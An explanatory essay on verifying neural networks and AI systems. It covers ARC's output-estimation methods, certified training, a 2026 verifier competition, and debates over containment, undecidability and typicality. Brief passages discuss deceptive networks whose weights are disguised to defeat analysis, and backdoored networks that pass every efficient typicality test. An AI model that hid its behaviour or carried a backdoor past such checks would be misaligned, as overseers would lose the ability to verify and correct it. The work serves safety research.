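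Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that larger random networks also favour simple functions. In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues found that this preference depends on components such as ReLU units. Chris Mingard and colleagues found in 2021 that training partly follows the same preference. Among the functions that fit the data, training tends to find those that random weights would produce more often.

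Trained networks are not typical random networks. If a random classifier sorted 1,000 images into ten classes by guessing independently, it would get them all right with probability 10^(−1,000). A random network's answers are not independent guesses, so the true probability may be much larger, but a randomly drawn network will still practically never be useful.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely random weights are to behave like a given trained network. It connects this probability with description length. Suppose two people share an endless list of random weight settings, and a fraction 2^(−k) of all settings behave like the trained network. One person can then describe the network's behaviour to the other by giving the position of the first match in the list, which takes about k bits. A probability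 of 10^(−1,000) corresponds to about 3,300 bits.

Whether a theorem about random networks applies to trained ones depends on how likely a random network is to resemble a trained one. If a method fails on one random network in a billion, and networks like the trained ones make up less than a billionth of the total, the method could fail on every one of them. A preference for simple functions does not guarantee easy checking either. Li and Vitanyi proved that when inputs are drawn from the universal distribution, which favors simple inputs, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time.

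### Estimating outputs without running the network

Some safety questions concern how often a network does something, such as producing a dangerous output. The usual way to estimate this is to run the network on many random inputs and count. This works badly for rare events, because one with a probability of one in a billion will probably not appear in a million runs.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems safe, want to estimate such quantities from the weights instead. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular random network and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs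 without running the network.

The algorithm tracks cumulants, which are summary statistics of a set of varying quantities. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
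2. At each layer, the network forms weighted sums. The algorithm calculates the cumulants of these sums from the weights.
3. The network then applies ReLU. The algorithm approximates ReLU by a series of polynomials and uses it to estimate the cumulants of the results. For example, if a sum has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is Gaussian, its average after ReLU is about 0.4.
4. It repeats these steps up to the output and returns the estimated average.

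The user chooses the highest order K that the algorithm tracks. Ignoring higher orders causes little error because different units in a wide random network are only weakly related. Their covariances are around 1/√n in a network n units wide, or 1/16 at a width of 256, and later terms of the series contain higher powers of this number. A unit's covariance with itself does not shrink in this way, so the algorithm has to treat the terms that contain it more exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this more exact treatment, the error no longer fell as networks became wider.

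The squared error provably falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ for networks of fixed depth. If the required accuracy is high enough, the best version of the method needs n times fewer operations than sampling to reach it, up to constant factors. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Nobody knows whether any such method can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy increases. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

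The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step so that its average output was the probability that a number exceeds 3. When that probability is below one in 5,695, sampling with a computing budget of 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero. With a similar budget, the algorithm had a relative error of under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower than this, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

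### Whether the estimates carry over to trained networks

So far, results about random networks do not carry over to trained ones. The theorem limits the squared error averaged over all random weights, so a group of networks with a share p of the probability can have an average squared error up to 1/p times that limit. Useful networks make up such a small share that the limit on their error is too large to be informative.

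ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the lowest-order departures from them. According to the paper, training can make particular higher-order departures important, and the algorithm would have to know which ones to track. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once the weights are no longer random.

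ARC's researchers hope to solve the problem by giving the algorithm advice about the network's structure. A second program would update this advice at each training step. They have tested parts of this idea on small cases. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. *AlgZoo* collects trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that perform simple tasks. It discusses three recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. The researchers fully understand the smallest but not the largest. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC writes that its researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure in this way, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

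He also explains why the plan involves watching training as well as inspecting the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer learns more from its text than from its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. Ordinary training may never produce this worst case, but a method that has to withstand a deceptive network cannot assume that it won't.

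Experiments on trained language models have had mixed results. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compare two ways of estimating how often a small model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the output, samples them more often and corrects for this in its estimate. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its internal values. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Extrapolation could still be useful when nobody can find an input that leads to the output.

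ARC's researchers expect the outputs of recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than those of non-recurrent networks, even when the weights are random. This is because networks that reuse the same weights at each step can carry out any computation, and structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance.

### Training networks to be checkable

Training can also make networks easier to check. A ReLU unit is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the range being checked. A verifier can treat stable units as linear and needs to consider two cases only for the unstable ones. In 2019, Kai Xiao and colleagues changed the training process to favour stable units and reported that verification became 4 to 13 times faster.

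Another method, interval bound propagation, takes a lowest and a highest value for each input and calculates from these a lowest and a highest value for every unit, layer by layer. These bounds are always valid but often too wide, because the method ignores how units vary together. For a number x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. These errors build up over the layers, and in an ordinarily trained network the final bounds are often useless. Training that penalises wide bounds produces weights for which the bounds stay narrow enough to prove something.

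Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with a recent version of this method. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. An image counts as certified if the verifier proves that the network classifies it correctly under every change to its pixels within a small limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets each value change by up to 2.

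| Images and limit | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

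Networks that can be checked are much less accurate. Ordinarily trained classifiers label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range can fool them on nearly every image, so almost none of their answers can be certified as robust. Networks that can be certified at that limit misclassify more than two fifths of the unchanged images, so a developer who selects only for capability would not choose them.

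The two networks at 2/255 show that a network can be robust even when a verifier cannot confirm it. The verifier certified a smaller share of images for the wide network than for the standard one, but it also left more than twice as many unsettled. If all the unsettled images were robust, the share of robust images would be 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the standard one, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, and those checks used about 35 days of computing.

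How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it is harder to verify but computes the same function, just as renumbering a Turing machine's states leaves its behavior unchanged. For example, if a unit's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, the unit is stable, meaning its ReLU is always on. Since z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), the program can replace that unit with two that switch on or off as z crosses 2.

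### The 2026 competition

The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe is the main comparison of verifiers. In 2026, the regular part contained 3,373 checks, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that tries an attack and then one round of rough bounds solved 1,551, or 46 per cent.

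Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. The first checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

The 94 per cent comes from a selected set of tests, so it is not the share of trained networks that a verifier can check. Researchers propose the tests, and entrants vote on which ones belong in the regular part. Some tests are harder than average because they exclude images that a basic method can already handle. Others use artificial networks, including the translated formulas described above. In the certified-training test, 18 of the 60 checks were chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to finish them in 1,000 seconds.

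Wrong answers are also harder to detect than in the work on five-state machines, where Coq checked the whole proof. Nobody knows the correct answer to most checks in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers ask for a counterexample and run the network on it, but if every tool wrongly reports a proof, no one notices. One test therefore contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The organisers recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding adds a further difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

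The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears in only 18 checks, some of which allow a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as today's language models, have about 70,000 parameters each and classify about 60 per cent of unchanged images correctly. The language test covers classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Their input is a list of numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence, and the verifiers do not check that model.

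## Arguments about verifying AI systems from undecidability and typicality

Writers on AI safety draw conflicting conclusions from results like these. Some infer from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify advanced AI systems in general (the impossibility argument). Others reply that builders need to verify only the systems they choose to build (the design reply). Some add that hard cases are too rare to matter (the rarity argument).

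### The impossibility argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, discuss a hypothetical machine that far surpasses the best human minds. They ask whether a checker could decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. To prove that no such checker exists, they describe a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I and works as follows:

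1. It runs T on I.
2. If T halts, it carries out an action that harms humans.

Running T is harmless because T has no connection to the outside world, so the program does harm exactly when T halts on I. A correct checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every Turing machine, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes some harmful operation. They conclude that no control program can stop the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

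The proof uses a single program and varies only its input (T and I). The result therefore matters even to builders who care about only one particular program, since that program's behavior can be undecidable across its inputs. But the difficulty arises only because the harmful action depends on the simulation's result. A program that simulates any Turing machine it receives, discards the result and does nothing else is harmless on every input, as anyone can see from its text. The ability to simulate every Turing machine therefore doesn't make a system impossible to verify.

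The definition of containment is also strict, because it requires the control program to allow every harmless run. A control program that blocks everything it cannot prove safe would prevent all harm. The theorem implies that it would also block some harmless runs, but not that these include the runs people want.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but write that it "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". One of their reasons is that people would write such machines in Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation. This reason is weak, because tools prove termination for many programs in general-purpose languages such as C. Their other reason, that the machine's input is the state of the world, is stronger. A proof about a program's effects on people needs a model of the world, and it holds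 only as far as the model is accurate. This limit would exist even if halting were decidable.

They also use the busy beaver problem to illustrate how hard containment would be in practice. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines were unsettled. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled all of them, although no single method can settle the machines of every size.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that this is not enough, because no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations, and because an advanced system may rewrite itself. To model rewriting, he considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions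 on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows that this conclusion does not follow. Let "safe" mean that a program halts on every input. Each program's successor first runs the old program on input 0. If the result is 7, the successor runs forever. Otherwise, it adds 1 to the old program's output. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. If the starting program always outputs 8, its successors always output 9, 10, 11 and so on. Each computes a different function from the last, and it is easy to prove that all of them halt. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every starting program, but a builder chooses the starting program. Gumbau Mezquita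 himself writes that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe without detection is an empirical question.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no checker can have all of the following properties when the range of inputs is unlimited:

- It never certifies a misaligned system (one that does not behave as intended).
- It never rejects an aligned one.
- It runs in polynomial time.

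Part of the argument combines Rice's theorem with the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. The relevant limit for these models is NP-hardness, not undecidability.

Agarwal also argues that a fast checker can examine only finitely many inputs. The example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a checker that tests no input there cannot tell them apart. This limits testing, but a checker that can read the classifier's parameters can compare the threshold with 0.05.

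Agarwal's experiment doesn't establish a general limit either. Interval bound propagation, which covers infinitely many inputs in one pass, certified a small trained network on up to 49 per cent of a target region but gave no answer for 64 per cent or more. The network had only two inputs and 32 hidden units, so it had at most 529 linear regions, and an exact method could check each one. The missing answers therefore come from the rough bounds that interval propagation computes.

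*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion, which is roughly what the theorems support. It argues that computational limits make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use unlikely, but acknowledges that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

### The design reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a particular program even though no procedure works for all programs. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. It argues that engineers could build one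 that does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary.

This was easier to say in 2021, because many AI agents now write and run their own code. A builder who wants a proof would have to give up or restrict this feature, for example by letting the agent run only code that comes with a proof.

Some programming languages already impose restrictions of this kind. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* mentions Idris and Coq, whose type checkers can guarantee that a program halts. Coq guarantees this for every program by accepting a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the input. Idris checks for termination only in functions where the programmer requests it.

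No language that guarantees halting can express every program that always halts. The accepted programs that turn one whole number into another can be numbered. A program that runs program n on the number n and adds 1 also always halts, but it differs from every program on the list. This is the diagonal argument again, but here the limitation matters little to a builder, because few people need that particular program.

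*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It proposes starting from a finite set of components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, one layer of a neural network always finishes its computation, so any finite stack of layers does too.

If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, a program can in principle run it on every input and check each output. This is rarely practical because there are too many inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A judge function checks each output before release, and the system replaces any rejected output with a fixed, acceptable one. Every released output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network computed.

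The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Running a model in a loop, as AI agents do, can also break the guarantee, because the system may never produce an output for the judge to examine. They propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. Its alignment is only decidable, and deciding it may still take too long.

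Tegmark and Omohundro propose in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that a powerful AI system should find the proofs. People would only have to understand the specification and the proof checker, which might be a few hundred lines long. The formal proof about five-state machines can be checked in the same way, but there the statement to prove was short and exact. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to harm no one.

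### The rarity argument

CSER also writes that making a program unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Alfonseca and colleagues accept something similar for today's software. They note that people run billions of programs without proofs of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that these are not the troublesome cases. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

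The claim about effort is plausible for software that people write, but hard cases can arise without effort. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult; it turned up in a list of all six-state machines. People don't write the weights of a neural network by hand either, so programmers' habits are no guide to how easy trained networks are to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues also suggest that approximate methods would at best leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Whether the error rate can be made arbitrarily small depends on how we count programs. On an optimal machine, for example, this cannot be done at every size.

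Applying a density theorem to AI systems requires a machine model, a probability distribution, and a reason to think that the systems people build are like random draws from that distribution. The table shows what the main results provide.

| Model and distribution | Are almost all cases easy? | Are built systems like random draws? |
|---|---|---|
| One-way Turing machines, all tables equally likely | Yes | No, the typical machine soon runs off the tape |
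| Normalized Turing machines, all tables equally likely | No generic algorithm exists | No reason known |
| Optimal machines, all bit strings equally likely | No | No, the typical program is a tiny interpreter followed by random data |
| Any inputs, universal distribution | Not for a never-wrong halting checker that always stops | Li and Vitanyi give a partial argument |
| Wide neural networks, Gaussian weights | Yes, for estimating average outputs | Only before training |

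None of these results both shows that typical cases are easy to decide and gives a good reason to expect deployed systems to be typical. The result on random networks comes closest, but it describes a network only before training, when the network is useless.

Adding or removing finitely many programs also doesn't change a set's density. All the software people have ever written is a finite set, so its density is zero. A generic algorithm changed to give no answer on any of these programs would still be generic. The same problem could affect future programs, since every useful program may lie in a set of density zero. For one-way machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure decides only programs that never go round a loop.

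Training makes the problem worse because it selects for performance, which can favour networks that random drawing would almost never produce. A method that works on nearly all random networks may fail on these. A reviewer also cannot always confirm that a network is typical by examining it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some kinds of network can pass every efficient test for typicality without being typical.

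### A checker that answers on 99 per cent of random networks

Suppose a checker is never wrong and gives an answer on 99 per cent of random networks. A company trains a network and wants to know whether the checker will give an answer on it. If the company had drawn the network at random, the chance would be 99 per cent. But it chose the network because it performs well, so the chance depends on how performance and ease of checking are related.

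The 99 per cent figure alone gives only an upper limit on failures. If half of all random networks perform well enough, the 1 per cent on which the checker fails can make up at most 2 per cent of that half.

| Share of random networks that perform well enough | Largest possible share of these on which the checker fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

Useful networks make up far less than 1 per cent of random networks, so the checker might give an answer for all of the useful ones or for none of them.

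Selection can reverse the odds. Suppose that one in a million of the networks that the checker can handle is useful, compared with one in a thousand of the others. Out of a billion random networks, the checker handles 99 per cent, or 990 million, of which 990 are useful. The other 10 million include 10,000 useful ones. The checker therefore fails on 91 per cent of useful networks, although it fails on only 1 per cent of all networks. This could happen if, for example, the checker relied on units being nearly independent and useful networks needed units that work together. If the two rates were swapped, the checker would fail on only about one useful network in 99,000. We can't tell from the 99 per cent figure which case applies.

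The company can run the checker on its network. If the checker gives an answer, the answer is correct, and how often it succeeds on other networks doesn't matter. If it gives no answer, the company has learned nothing about whether the network is safe. A checker that always answered and was right on 99 per cent of random networks would be less useful, because its answer on the trained network could be wrong.

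Earlier networks from the same training process would be a better guide than random ones. If the checker had answered on all 300 in a random sample of them, it would probably fail to answer on fewer than 1 per cent of networks from that process, because a checker with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of answering on all 300. This evidence needs no density theorem, but it may not apply after the company changes the architecture, the data or the scale.

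### Capability first, checking afterwards

The design reply needs only one useful system with a proof, however rare such systems are, so refuting the rarity argument does not affect it. For example, no generic algorithm exists for normalized Turing machines, but anyone can pick a normalized machine that halts at its first step and prove that it does. For one-way machines, a checker can decide halting in almost all cases, but this does not help anyone find a useful machine.

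One problem with the design reply is that developers rarely choose a system because it is easy to check. Melo and colleagues say that developers usually train a model first and interpret it afterwards, and they want to reverse that order. A developer who follows the usual order needs a checker that works on whatever training produces. The programs that training produces are a much smaller class than all programs, so Rice's theorem does not rule out such a checker, but nobody has shown that the class is easy to check.

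Reversing the order can reduce performance, as the low accuracy of certifiable image classifiers shows. A company that insisted on proofs would have to accept such losses while its competitors did not. CSER argues only that predicting an AI system's behaviour is not impossible in principle, and it accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice.

A filter avoids part of this drawback by letting the developer keep the capable network and prove something about the system that contains it. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that should output a probability but may produce any number. A final step that replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1 guarantees that the output is in the valid range. The proof does not involve the weights, but it also does not show that the probability is accurate.

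Filters of this kind work when a short program can recognise a bad output. For many of the harms people worry about, such as subtly misleading advice or a series of individually harmless actions that together cause damage, nobody knows how to write such a program. If no checker can verify the network itself either, the developer has to choose a less capable system, restrict what the system can do, or deploy it without a proof.
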